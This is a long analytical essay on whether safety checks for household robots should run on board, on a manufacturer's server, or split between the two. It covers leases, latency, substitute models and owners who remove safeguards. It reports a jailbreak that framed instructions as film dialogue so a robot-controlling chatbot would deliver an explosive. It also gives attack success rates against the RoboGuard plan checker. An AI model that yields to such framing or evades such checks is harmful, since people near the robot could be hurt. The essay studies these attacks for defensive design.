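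Matic, a Californian company with more than 13,000 robot vacuums in homes, markets them on privacy. In *Twice the Intelligence. Still Nothing Leaves Your Home*, its chief executive, Navneet Dalal (2026), writes that putting all the intelligence on the robot took the company years because everything had to fit a consumer's budget, a battery and a small body that mustn't overheat. He also says the robot processes spoken commands entirely on board. Twelve days earlier, however, Mathews (2026) had explained on the same website, in *How does Matic Cues voice & gesture control handle my data?*, that the robot detects its wake word and gestures on board but sends the recording of each command to Google's Gemini.

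These statements can't both be right, and Mathews's is much more detailed. According to Mathews, going fully local would also limit what the robot understands. Gemini handles more than 70 languages, whereas the on-board replacement Matic is planning will probably understand only the 20 or 30 most common commands, perhaps only in English.

The discrepancy is a good argument for inspection, which Matic endorses. Matic (2026) wrote that it published the code of its remote-access system because "trust us" isn't good enough for a camera that drives through people's homes. That code covers the link between phone and robot, so reading it wouldn't show where the voice commands go.

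Sören Beye, who makes Valetudo, says the project has no commercial interest, and credits the researcher Dennis Giese with finding new ways for people to gain "actual ownership" of their vacuums. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a commercial interest and offers both cloud-based and on-board models. It first released its on-board model only to selected testers, which shows that a model can run locally without being open to public inspection.

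### Owners who remove the safeguard

The main objection is that some owners will remove the safety check if they have final control over the robot. This mainly weakens the ownership argument. The reliability argument and most of the inspection argument would still hold if the check were published but locked to the robot, although the lock might fail.

One reply is that few owners will bother. The best figure is Beye's estimate that Valetudo has "a few thousand" users after years of development, which is tiny in a market where, according to The Body Problem, iRobot alone has sold over fifty million devices. But Beye is guessing from downloads and the size of a support group, since the software doesn't send back usage data. More importantly, Valetudo replaces only the cloud service and keeps the manufacturer's software, so its users' vacuums still have whatever safety limits they came with.

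Experience with language models and phones also counts against this reply. Once one skilled person has put an altered language model on Hugging Face, everyone else can simply download it. Unlocking a phone once took a specialist, but later even a dry-cleaner would do it. The number of people who modify robots today is therefore weak evidence of how many would do so if it took one click.

Another reply is that the law can punish misuse. Assault is a crime whoever wrote the robot's software, and Zittrain prefers remedies after the fact where they work well. Server control doesn't always act sooner either, since OpenAI cut off the engineer with the motorised rifle only after the rifle had fired. But Zittrain gives reasons for this preference, not figures on deterrence, and the preference is weakest for physical harm. Punishment also does nothing to stop an owner who disables a check because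 it is annoying and never imagines that anyone will get hurt.

The last reply is that physical limits remain. This is plainly true of Reachy Mini, which is 28 centimetres tall, weighs 1.5 kilograms and can move its head, body and antennas, so it could do very little damage even without safety software. Pluralistic, Doctorow's newsletter, distinguishes a computer that can't run a program from one that could but is programmed not to. A motor too weak to crush a hand is like the first, but a force cap in the low-level controller is closer to the second, because someone with enough access can rewrite it.

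Physical limits are the best-supported of the three replies for small robots, but they offer little protection against the hazards that plan checks are meant to catch. Even a very weak robot could hand a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, which is a choking hazard. A humanoid that unloads a dishwasher can't be limited in the same way, because it has to be much stronger than Reachy Mini and handle knives.

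## The case for dividing checks between robot and server

A robot can split its safety checks with a server. It can avoid collisions, keep its balance and stop by itself, while a larger model on the server checks whether a plan makes sense for the people and objects in the room. The robot then stays physically safe without a connection and gets the server's better assessment of its plans when it is connected. It is hard to decide what the robot may do while it can't reach the server.

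### Dividing by time scale

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Takeshi Ando divides a robot's work among the cloud, a computer on the site (the "edge") and the robot itself. The cloud handles work that can wait for seconds or days, such as long-range planning and learning from many robots at once. The edge computer handles work due within milliseconds or seconds, including checking plans. The robot handles anything more urgent, so collision avoidance and the emergency stop always run on the robot.

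Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, divides authority in a similar way. The cloud may propose plans but should not be able to stop the robot directly. The edge computer approves, rejects or changes each proposal, and the robot makes the final decision on moving and stopping. In a home, the plan check would run on a machine in the owner's possession, so Ando's design is closer to local control than its use of the cloud might suggest. A manufacturer that wanted the check to bind the owner would have to move approval to its own servers, which Ando doesn't propose.

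Google's figures for its hosted planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, support keeping the fast checks on the robot. Hansen and Xu report that it scored 91.3% at picking out the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Google's *ストリーミングによるロボット工学*, a developer guide in Japanese, also gives a limit of one image a second for the planner's live connection, and someone walking towards the robot covers more than a metre in that time.

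### What the cloud sends to the robot

Ando argues that a model's output should be treated as a proposal, not a command. The cloud or edge model would fill in a structured form, the Action Proposal Contract, which other software can inspect and reject. If the plan is for the robot to bring someone a glass of water, the form names the goal, a tested handover routine, and the end state (this person holding the glass). It lists what must be true first, such as a clear path and an authorised user, and sets limits on speed, force and where the robot may go. It also records the model's confidence in its perception, whether a human must approve the action, and an identifier that lets investigators replay the decision.

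Two further fields matter most when a connection is unreliable. The fallback policy specifies whether the robot should stop, back away, ask for clarification or hand over to a remote operator if verification fails. The time-to-live makes an old proposal expire before the robot can act on it. In Ando's example, a proposal expires after 500 milliseconds, or sooner if the robot updates its estimate of where things are.

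Many checks that might run on a server take longer than half a second. RoboGuard's took more than seven seconds in the benchmark described earlier, so a proposal with a half-second time-to-live would expire long before the result arrived. A check that slow has to approve a whole task, or set limits in advance that faster software applies to each proposal, because it can't approve movements one at a time. Ando describes no experiment, so the form remains untested in practice.

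### A slow check and a fast one

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of setting limits in advance and proposes two gates. A decision gate checks plans for dangers that depend on meaning and context, which may need a large, slow model. An action gate checks motor commands and changes any that would break a physical limit. The action gate can also make cautious adjustments until the decision gate finishes, so the robot doesn't have to either freeze or move unchecked while it waits.

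Their main example is a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a simple rule about hot objects and children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would instead translate the danger into a zone around the child, which the action gate stops the robot from entering. The zone might extend 1 metre for a hot pan, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk. The robot then slows down, goes around and puts the pan somewhere farther away. The decision gate rejects the plan only if the action gate can't keep that distance.

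Kim and colleagues' example suggests how a server could help without constant contact, although they don't put the decision gate on a manufacturer's server. Once the robot has received the instruction to stay a metre away, it can keep obeying it during an outage. RoboGuard would allow the same thing, because a language model writes its rules and conventional software enforces them. But the stored rule covers only the dangers the server has already identified, so if the connection drops before the child walks in, the robot will stay only the ordinary 0.3 metres away.

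This is a position paper with no experiment, but Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a related design in *LEASH*. Their system reviews the task before the robot starts and each action before it runs. It also reviews two operations that are hard to undo, opening the gripper and pouring, just before they happen. This last review catches changes since the robot set off, such as a hand that has moved into the basket where the robot is about to drop a knife.

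In early tests, a general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds per review, and a task needed ten or more reviews, so the waiting came to over three minutes. Zhu and colleagues switched to "decision models", which return a score instead of writing an answer. The reviews then lengthened the average run by only 1.66%, from 245.21 to 249.28 seconds.

Across 276 simulated runs per planner, the share of runs with actual or likely harm fell from 11.23% to zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and from 61.23% to 12.68% for the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The robot also completed more tasks safely with the reviews. One of the two decision models was a service that OpenAI sells over the internet, so a check on someone else's server can apparently be quick enough to review individual actions. However, the added time was only 1.66% because these robots were very slow. The same four seconds would add about 14%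 to a half-minute task.

More checks can also make a robot too cautious to be useful. Kim and colleagues warn that if every gate applies its strictest standard, the robot will stop needlessly or reject workable plans. Zhu and colleagues saw similar behavior in a physical arm working beside a mannequin. With the reviews on, four of the five planners caused no harm in 13 tasks each, but none of the four safely completed either of two tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and passing someone a knife. They did no better at these two tasks without the reviews, so the planners were probably responsible for most of the excess caution, which a household robot would still need to overcome to help in the kitchen.

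Several checks are also useful because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe acts. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science Robotics*, calls for layered guardrails for this reason. Five of its nine authors also built RoboGuard. In one case it cites, someone got past the manufacturer's guardrails by presenting the instructions as film dialogue, and persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the three defences the team wants: explicit written rules for the model, checkpoints at several stages, and training data that covers safety. All three could work entirely on the robot, so *Beyond alignment* supports using layers but leaves open whether any of them should be on a server.

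### Warnings without steering

Avride, which runs hundreds of delivery robots on city pavements, gives the cloud a smaller role. Nefedov (2026) explains in *Context is king* that the robots drive themselves using on-board software. Every few seconds they blur the faces and number plates in a camera snapshot and send it to the cloud, where a vision-language model looks for unusual situations described in its instructions. Avride wants its robots to avoid crime scenes, for example, and wet cement, which looks like ordinary pavement. If the model flags a serious situation, it alerts a remote assistant, who can watch the live video and make sure the robot stays clear.

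The cloud model never steers, because Avride thinks it would be unsafe to rely on a connection and accept the delay. If the connection fails, the robot presumably keeps driving without the warnings, so this layer fails open. That is tolerable only because the on-board software already handles pedestrians and traffic lights. The warnings can also come too late. At walking pace, a robot covers about seven metres in five seconds, so it could be in the cement before the model receives a picture of it. Nefedov, who heads Avride's delivery business, gives no figures for missed dangers or false alarms.

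Avride hopes to move the model onto the robots once models shrink and on-board computers improve. This suggests that one of the two reasons for dividing checks may be temporary. Meaning-based checks run in the cloud largely because the models are too big to run on the robot, which may change. Balance and emergency stops will stay on the robot because a round trip to a server will always be too slow for them.

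### Google DeepMind's arrangement

Google DeepMind sells the parts for a robot whose safety checks are divided between the robot and a server. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, June 2025) announced the VLA that runs on the robot but, as described earlier, depended on the hosted Live API for semantic safety.

According to Parada's interview in *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, the product was only the VLA. Developers had to add the safety layer and the low-level controller themselves. Google recommended connecting the robot to the Live API but did not require it.

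Google DeepMind's July 2026 documentation for the second version still recommends a separate reasoning model for semantic safety. The company's newest reasoning model, ER 2, runs on a server. Developers register the VLA as a tool that ER 2 can call, so the server plans the task and checks that it is safe, while the robot works out the movements.

Without a connection, that robot can still move, but it loses its planner, its semantic safety check and the feature that halts it when someone comes near. If the developer lets people instruct the VLA directly during an outage, the robot could carry out a request that ER 2 would have refused. If the VLA takes instructions only from ER 2, the robot stops working until the connection returns. Neither the VLA's documentation nor the launch announcement specifies which option developers should choose.

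This is awkward because Parada presents On-Device 2 as the model for robots that have to work without internet access. A developer who wants semantic safety on such a robot can't rely on ER 2 and would have to run another reasoning model on the robot or a nearby computer. Google DeepMind also limits its safety evaluation mainly to stationary two-armed robots, so the results don't cover a humanoid walking around a home. Its arrangement is a good example of how to divide the checks, but it leaves the behavior of a disconnected robot to whoever builds the robot.

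### Leases and how long they should last

A lease partly solves the problem of outages, because the robot can keep working until its permission runs out. The manufacturer has to choose how long the permission lasts, $T$, and how often the robot renews it, $r$.

Suppose the robot renews its lease at noon. If the manufacturer decides a moment later to grant no more renewals, the robot can go on working for almost the whole of $T$. If the decision comes just before the next renewal is due, a time $r$ has already passed and only $T-r$ is left. So:

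$$T-r \;\leq\; \text{time until the withdrawal takes effect} \;\leq\; T$$

The same reasoning gives the outage that the robot can survive. In the worst case, the connection drops just before a renewal, when the robot has $T-r$ of permission left. It will survive any outage shorter than that, provided it renews as soon as the connection returns. Two possible settings give very different robots:

| Lease length ($T$) | Renewal interval ($r$) | Time until a withdrawal takes effect | Outages the robot always survives | Renewals per day |
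|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | Under 23 hours | 24 |
| 1 minute | 10 seconds | 50 to 60 seconds | Under 50 seconds | 8,640 |

The long lease lets a robot work through most of a day without internet, even if its owner is using it to threaten people. The short lease would stop such a robot within a minute, but it would also stop any robot whose router takes two minutes to restart. The short lease also puts far more load on the manufacturer, because a million robots would send 100,000 renewal requests a second, compared with about 280 on the long lease.

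No choice of $T$ and $r$ avoids this conflict. A withdrawal may not take effect for up to $T$, which is always longer than $T-r$, the longest outage the robot is sure to survive. The robot has to respond the same way whether the manufacturer has cut it off or the router has failed, because it receives nothing in either case.

A manufacturer can stop a connected robot sooner than $T$ by having it treat an explicit refusal as an order to stop. The robot will then stop at its next renewal, at most an hour away on the long lease and ten seconds away on the short one. The full $T$ applies only to robots that the refusal doesn't reach, including those whose owners have disconnected them on purpose.

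Even the one-minute lease is too slow to prevent a single violent act, which may take only a second or two. The motorised rifle in the OpenAI case fired in response to one spoken command. Leases are better suited to ending misuse that someone has already reported, so a robot still needs a plan check to catch the first harmful plan.

Zhu and colleagues make permissions so short that granting one serves as a plan check. Their planner has no standing permission, and each approval covers only the current task, action or operation. They call these approvals leases, citing a 1989 paper by Cary Gray and David Cheriton on keeping copies of files consistent across a network, but their leases end with the action rather than at a set time. If a server granted these leases, the robot could finish its current action after a withdrawal or an outage but could not start another.

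### Doing less while offline

When a lease runs out, the robot can lose some functions and keep others. A robot that has been offline for an hour might still carry laundry and return to its charger, but refuse to handle knives or use the stove. A manufacturer could arrange this by giving each function its own lease, such as a minute for the stove and a day for the laundry. Standing still or putting something down safely would need no lease.

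This eases the conflict in the arithmetic, because the functions that keep working through a long outage are the ones that can do the least harm. It also gives the owner less reason to disconnect the robot on purpose, since doing so makes it less capable. Ando proposes interrupting robots' network traffic and recording whether their performance degrades safely.

A good list of offline functions is hard to draw up, however, because semantic dangers depend on the situation. A manufacturer would probably allow the robot to fetch food offline, but the robot could then bring an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it. Removing every function that could be dangerous in some context would leave the robot able to do very little. During an outage, someone who can't get out of bed may most need the robot to fetch medicine, which is also one of its riskiest functions. Reducing the robot's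 functions therefore works best when the robot can also check plans itself, even if its check is less capable than the server's.

### Altering the half that stays at home

A divided system still depends on software in the home that sends plans to the server and follows its answer. An owner who can change that software can cut the connection to the server, unless a hardware lock prevents it. A lease has the same weakness, since it works only if the robot stops when its permission expires.

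Kim and colleagues require their guardrail to be "non-bypassable at execution time", meaning every plan and command must pass through it before reaching the motors. This is a sound rule for containing an unreliable planner. But they are mainly concerned with model errors and deceptive inputs from outsiders, and they don't explain how the guardrail would hold against someone with administrator access to the robot.

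The working systems assume a cooperative owner too. Zhu and colleagues keep their safety rules in a written prompt that users can adapt. Parada invited developers to retrain Google DeepMind's on-device VLA for new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations, and those developers are responsible for connecting a semantic safety check. These choices are sensible for people who want their robot to be safe, but dividing the checks is no stronger than a server-side check alone against an owner who doesn't.

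### Checks that fail together

Having two checks is most useful if they make different mistakes. The chance that a dangerous plan gets past both is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

Suppose each check misses one dangerous plan in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss one dangerous plan in a hundred. If the second check misses half of the plans that the first misses, they will both miss one in twenty. If they make the same mistakes, they will both miss one in ten, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed.

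Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their proposal. Models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so a second model may be less independent than it looks. They call for ways to measure the risk of shared failure but offer no measurements. The risk is probably greater if a manufacturer puts a small model on the robot and a larger one from the same family on its server, which would be the cheapest way to build a divided system.

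The experiments by Zhu and colleagues offer weak evidence that a planner and a reviewer from the same company share blind spots. They compared two reviewers, OpenAI's decision service and an alternative called Jev, on three OpenAI planners. OpenAI's reviewer allowed one more harmful run in 276 than Jev with GPT-6 Astra, five more with GPT-6 Luna, and the same number with GPT-6.1 Sol. Shared blind spots could produce that pattern, but so could a reviewer that is simply less accurate, which Zhu and colleagues favour as the explanation. To separate the two explanations, they would have to test whether the planner and the reviewer make mistakes on the same scenes.

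Separate models can also fail together because they receive the same information. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the planner and all three gates follow the same 13 safety rules and use the same cameras. All four are likely to miss a danger that the rules omit or the cameras can't see. Kim and colleagues suggest adding separate sensors to confirm what the robot sees. A simple on-board check with fixed rules would also help. It would understand far less than a hosted model, but an error in that model's training wouldn't affect it, so it could catch some unsafe plans that both the hosted model and a smaller model from the same family would approve.

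## Whether a server-side check can bind an owner

A server-side check binds an owner if its refusal stops the robot even when the owner wants the job done. Dividing the checks doesn't guarantee this, because it still relies on software in the home to act on the server's refusal. Whether any server can bind an owner depends mainly on what it sends to the robot. It may send only "allow" or "refuse" for a plan the robot has made, or it may supply the plan or the movements, so that a refusal leaves the robot without them.

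### Answering and supplying

Microsoft Paint asks Microsoft's servers to approve each picture, but the user's own chip can draw it, so a refusal works only because Paint won't start without approval. In the motorised rifle case, OpenAI supplied the model that responded to the engineer's spoken commands, so the engineer lost that model when OpenAI cut off access, whatever other software was on the machine.

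A robot that makes its own plans and sends them away for checking is in the same position as Paint. Suppose its planner decides to leave a knife in a child's bedroom and the server refuses. The robot still has a complete plan, and its VLA and motors can still carry it out. Only the on-board software that waits for the server's answer prevents this, and the owner has the computer that software runs on. A lease is the same kind of answer, except that it stays valid for longer.

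When the planner runs on a server, the owner has less to work with, because each new job needs a new set of steps and the robot never receives them if the server refuses. If the server supplies movements instead of steps, the robot runs out of them even sooner. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for adapting Google's on-device VLA to a humanoid, uses batches of movements that cover 1.6 seconds. A robot that received batches of that length from a server would have no movements left 1.6 seconds after the last batch arrived, so it would not need a lease.

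This gives three conditions to look for. Let $N$ mean that the robot needs the server's contribution to do the job, $S$ that the owner can get an adequate substitute, and $L$ that the motors accept commands only from an approved source. Then:

$$\text{a refusal binds the owner} \iff N \wedge (\neg S \vee L)$$

A bare answer normally fails at $N$, because a robot with a plan can move without permission. Hardware locks are the way to make $L$ true. They would also make $N$ true, because the motors would then need the server's approval.

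| What the server sends | What the owner would have to replace | When a refusal binds |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "refuse" | No ability | Only with a hardware lock |
| A lease | No ability | Only with a hardware lock, once the lease expires |
| A plan | The planner | With a hardware lock, or while no adequate substitute exists |
| Movements | The VLA | With a hardware lock, or while no adequate substitute exists |

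Without a lock, then, everything depends on how good the substitutes are.

### Replacing the model that moves the robot

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) is the largest direct comparison of hosted and local models. It tested three hosted models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) and five VLAs that can run on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, between September 17 and October 28, 2026. Operators in places such as homes, offices and food courts made up tasks using whatever objects were nearby. They ran two models in turn on the same robot with the same objects, without knowing which model was which.

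Of these comparisons, 901 were between a hosted model and a VLA. The hosted model got further with the task in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and they tied in 242. The VLA therefore did at least as well in 56% of cases, though both may have failed in some of the ties. Results also varied by hosted model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made 12.1 and 11 percentage points more progress than the VLAs on average, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less.

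None of the systems was reliable. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking things up and opening or closing them, and no system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. The hosted models did better than the VLAs, so an owner who lost access to them would have lost some capability, but even the hosted models could not have run a household.

The VLAs did far better after training on the specific task. For each task, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a person steering the robot through it 100 times, retrained the VLAs on those recordings and gave each VLA 25 attempts. One VLA, π0.5, completed 84% of its attempts on a research-grade arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. The hosted models weren't included in this test. An owner would probably get lower figures in a changing home, because the recordings came from the same robot and place as the test. Still,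 the results show that a model outside the manufacturer's control can become dependable at a narrow job.

A substitute also has to work on the owner's robot. One VLA, LingBot-VLA v2, opened a drawer in every attempt on the research arm, but the evaluators stopped it for safety after one attempt at a drawer task on the two-armed robot. No VLA completed any of the five tasks on the Unitree G1 humanoid, even after retraining. For now, humanoid owners have much weaker substitutes than owners of robot arms.

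*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated test in which GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, chose every movement target in RoboDojo, a set of 42 tabletop tasks. Astra completed 22.5% of its attempts, against 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 publicly listed robot models. Astra did better than DM0.5 on open-ended tasks (31% against 2.1%) but worse on precision tasks (4% against 16.8%). In a task that involved pouring liquid into a cup, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the best public model 42%.

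Part of Astra's lead may come from the task descriptions it received, since nobody reran the public models with the same text. Even so, its strengths are in working out what an instruction means, which is a planner's job. An owner couldn't have used just any language model to move the arms. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.9% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.9%.

Both studies leave out probably the most likely substitute for a hosted model, an open-weight language model for planning paired with a separate VLA for movement. That pair would combine the strengths Zhang and colleagues found in different models, so the comparisons may make hosted models look harder to replace than they are.

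### Google's hosted and on-device models

Google DeepMind makes both kinds of model, so its tests show how much performance a robot loses when everything has to run on board. In June 2025, Parada published results for the company's flagship vision-language-action (VLA) model, whose larger part ran in the cloud, and for the first on-device version. On tests with new scenes, instructions and movements, the flagship succeeded about 60% to 75% of the time, the on-device model about 52% to 74%, and the previous best on-device model 11% to 36%. After training on fewer than 100 examples of each new task, the flagship reached 80% and the on-device model about 68%.

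The second on-device version, from July 2026, adapts to new robots much better than the first. According to Google DeepMind, its success rate after training on the Dexmate, a two-armed robot, was 75.6%, up from 33.3% for the first version. On the SO-101, a cheap robot arm, it was 53.3%, up from 6.7%. These figures don't compare it with the new flagship. The company describes the on-device model as competitive with larger models on familiar tasks, but limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

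Parada reported in July 2026 that the flagship could control a whole humanoid, including a hand with 22 independent movements that could tie knots. The on-device model has come close to the flagship on the tabletop jobs of 2025 but doesn't yet match its newer abilities. *CLIFT* is an attempt to narrow that gap by training the on-device model as a specialist for the G1.

Most owners can't download either model. Google DeepMind offers the on-device version only to selected testers, so most people can get it only if a manufacturer builds it into a robot. In that case, the owner has the part that moves the arms, and only the planner stays on the server.

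### Replacing the planner

Planners are probably the easiest part to replace, because many organisations publish capable language models for other purposes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores already reached by proprietary models. In early December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

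Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap between open and closed models at about four months. It also reports that the length of task models can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person, was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly 11 months. Two fitted curves are weak evidence for that projection, and Mozilla campaigns for open software. The report also says the gap "resets every release cycle", because each new closed model restores the lead.

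These scores come from language and computer tasks, so the lag for robot planning could be longer or shorter. The best open-weight models may be too large to run on a home computer, but an owner could run one on another company's servers, where the robot manufacturer's rules wouldn't apply.

Falling prices make substitutes more practical. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

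The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none involves a robot. The estimate measures the price of an answer, not whether the model behind it is free to download or small enough for a robot. Both models in the science example belong to OpenAI. Falling prices also help manufacturers as well as owners, because hosted checks get cheaper too. Still, the estimate suggests that once an ability is good enough for some purpose, it won't stay expensive for long.

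A manufacturer that runs the planner on its own servers can probably withhold its newest planning abilities for some months, but it can't withhold last year's for much longer, and those may be enough for what the owner wants to do.

### How good a substitute has to be

A substitute can be much worse than the hosted model and still be good enough to cause harm. A robot that washes up needs to succeed nearly every time, with many different objects, while one used to hurt a person may need to succeed only once. Driving into a bystander, one of the requests in the RoboGuard tests, also takes far less skill than carrying a stack of bowls. A model that completes 13% of its tasks would be useless for housework but could still injure someone.

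Across all the systems in *RoboColosseum*, robots completed 30.7% of the tasks that people rated easiest and 0.4% of those they rated hardest. Refusing to supply a model is therefore most likely to prevent harm that needs skill or a long series of correct steps, and does much less to prevent crude violence.

Some robots also let the owner control them in place of the model. To make their recordings, Nguyen and colleagues had people steer every robot manually, including the humanoid, and members of the public drove the Spot with the paintball gun over the internet. If a robot accepts manual control, a server that withholds its planner stops the robot from acting by itself, but the owner can still operate it.

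An owner who switches to a substitute also loses whatever safety checks came with the hosted model. In the *RoboColosseum* tests, evaluators had to stop two of the VLAs partway through a task because it was unsafe to continue. Hosted models can be dangerous too. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their official tests of Astra on physical robots after it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

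### What secrecy adds

A server can hide its check from the owner even when it can't make the robot obey. Tests of RoboGuard, which checks plans against rules that a language model writes for each scene, can be used to estimate how much hiding the check helps. Ravichandran and colleagues used an automated attacker that adapted its prompts to the system, and they varied how much information it had. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker had access only to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, 2.9% when it also had the map of the scene, 3.8% when it had the safety constraints instead of the map, and 5.2% when it had both.

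All four rates are low. The 2.9% and 5.2% rates are probably the most relevant to a home robot, because its owner could probably read the map it builds, while a server could keep the constraints hidden. These rates correspond to about six and eleven successes in 210 attempts. Hiding the constraints may therefore have nearly halved the number of successes, but results varied by about one percentage point between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

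No attacker in these tests could remove RoboGuard. The figures measure how often the check refuses, which is only half of what matters:

$$P(\text{plan stopped}) = P(\text{server refuses}) \times P(\text{refusal binds} \mid \text{server refuses})$$

Hiding the constraints makes the check harder to fool, which would raise the chance of stopping an attack from 94.8% to 97.1% if the owner can't get around a refusal. An owner who can make the robot ignore the server's answer doesn't need to fool the check, so the chance of stopping that owner's attack is zero with or without secrecy.

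Running a model on a server doesn't ensure that it will refuse unsafe requests, and people have gotten hosted models to produce unsafe robot plans. The server also relies on the robot for its map of the room, and the owner controls the cameras and computer that produce that map.

### Which owners it could stop

Careless owners are the easiest to stop because they aren't trying to get around the check. A simple refusal is enough, whether it comes from a server or the robot.

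A server-side check could also stop someone who acts on impulse, such as a person who orders the robot to hit a relative during an argument. That person is using the robot as the manufacturer sold it and has no time to modify it. An on-board check would stop them too, unless it came with an off switch. The same goes for children, visitors and anyone else who can give the robot orders but can't alter its software.

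Owners who find the check annoying are harder to predict. Most will probably tolerate it while removing it takes effort, as the small number of Valetudo users suggests. If someone releases a package that makes removal easy, these owners will quickly drop a check that only approves or refuses actions. They would keep using a server-side planner for longer, because the package would also have to include a planner that works with their robot and does the chores about as well. They may not accept a robot that does chores worse just to get rid of one annoying rule.

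A server-side check offers almost no protection against an owner with the skill and patience to alter the robot, unless a hardware lock enforces the server's answer. If the planner or VLA runs on the server, withholding it can still keep that owner from using the robot for a difficult task, especially if the robot is a humanoid, for which the substitutes are weakest. The server is unlikely to prevent a crude, violent act, because a poor substitute or manual control may be enough to carry it out.

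## What happens when the network, the server or the company fails

If robots need a server's answer before they act, the server can stop a dangerous owner by refusing, but any failure that keeps it from answering will stop everyone else too. How much this matters depends on what the robot was waiting for. A half-second delay is harmless if the robot hasn't set off yet, but it may be too long if its arm is already moving.

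### How long an answer takes

*Gemini Robotics* reports that the version of Google's model whose larger part runs in the cloud takes 250 milliseconds to get from a camera image to a movement. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* seems to misattribute this figure to Google's 2025 on-device model, for which Parada's announcement gives no cycle time. The figure is therefore reasonable for a good cloud system in 2025, but it isn't evidence of how quickly a robot can react by itself.

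A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers a noticeable distance in that time:

$$1\ \text{m/s} \times 0.25\ \text{s} = 0.25\ \text{m}$$

The robot travels 25 centimetres before it begins to respond to a child's hand or an opening door, and then needs more distance to stop.

A server can respond faster than the robot's own computer, even with network delay included. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimated delays for π0, a VLA with 2.7 billion parameters. It would take 53 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor, a computer that Nvidia makes for robots. On a data-centre chip, it would take 8 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 28 over 5G, including network delay. The server would be slower only over a poor connection, such as 4G to a distant data centre, which would take 273 milliseconds. These estimates are calculated from hardware specifications, and a well-tuned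 real system reached only 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a server reached over Wi-Fi 7 answered up to about three times faster than a Thor computer on the robot. It also cites a loss of up to about 45% in operating time when a robot runs its VLA model on its own battery. The server was close to the robot, and an owner could have one too, so getting the speed of a bigger computer doesn't require using the manufacturer's.

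*SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) tested a physically distant server. The researchers replayed video from a camera on a Unitree G1 humanoid and had vision-language models choose between going forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. One three-billion-parameter model took 5.2 seconds on a small robot computer, 0.39 seconds on a server beside the 5G network's equipment and 0.53 seconds in a data centre in Mumbai, of which the network round trip accounted for only 84 milliseconds. All the cloud requests finished within a second, but even the quickest model finished only 33% of its cloud requests within half a second.

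| Model and where it ran | Delay | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| π0 on a nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 (Jiang and colleagues, estimate) | 8 ms | 1 cm |
| π0 on the robot (Jiang and colleagues, estimate) | 53 ms | 5 cm |
| Google's cloud-hosted VLA (*Gemini Robotics*) | about 250 ms | 25 cm |
| π0 in a distant data centre over 4G (Jiang and colleagues, estimate) | 273 ms | 27 cm |
| Vision-language model in a distant data centre (Yet and colleagues) | 529 ms | 53 cm |
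| The same model on a small robot computer (Yet and colleagues) | 5,195 ms | 5.2 m |

A distant server can be the safer choice even for an urgent decision. In *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), a braking system that used a cloud model detected obstacles almost 20 metres earlier than one that used an on-board model, because the cloud model was larger and ran on faster hardware. The median round trip took 22 milliseconds, in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 60 centimetres, a small distance compared with the extra warning. But the result depends on the delay staying moderate, which isn't guaranteed on a network, and some of the planner requests described earlier took 13 seconds.

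### What delay does to a movement

*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how delay affected simulated robot arms' success rates on tasks such as picking a bowl off a moving cabinet or putting one down on a moving plate. With targets moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74% on another.

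The target moves only a centimetre in 100 milliseconds, so the size of the drop is surprising. Part of the explanation is that the later movements in a batch rely on an older picture. If the robot carries out $H$ movements from each batch and the answer takes $L$ steps to arrive, then in the simpler of Wen and colleagues' schedules:

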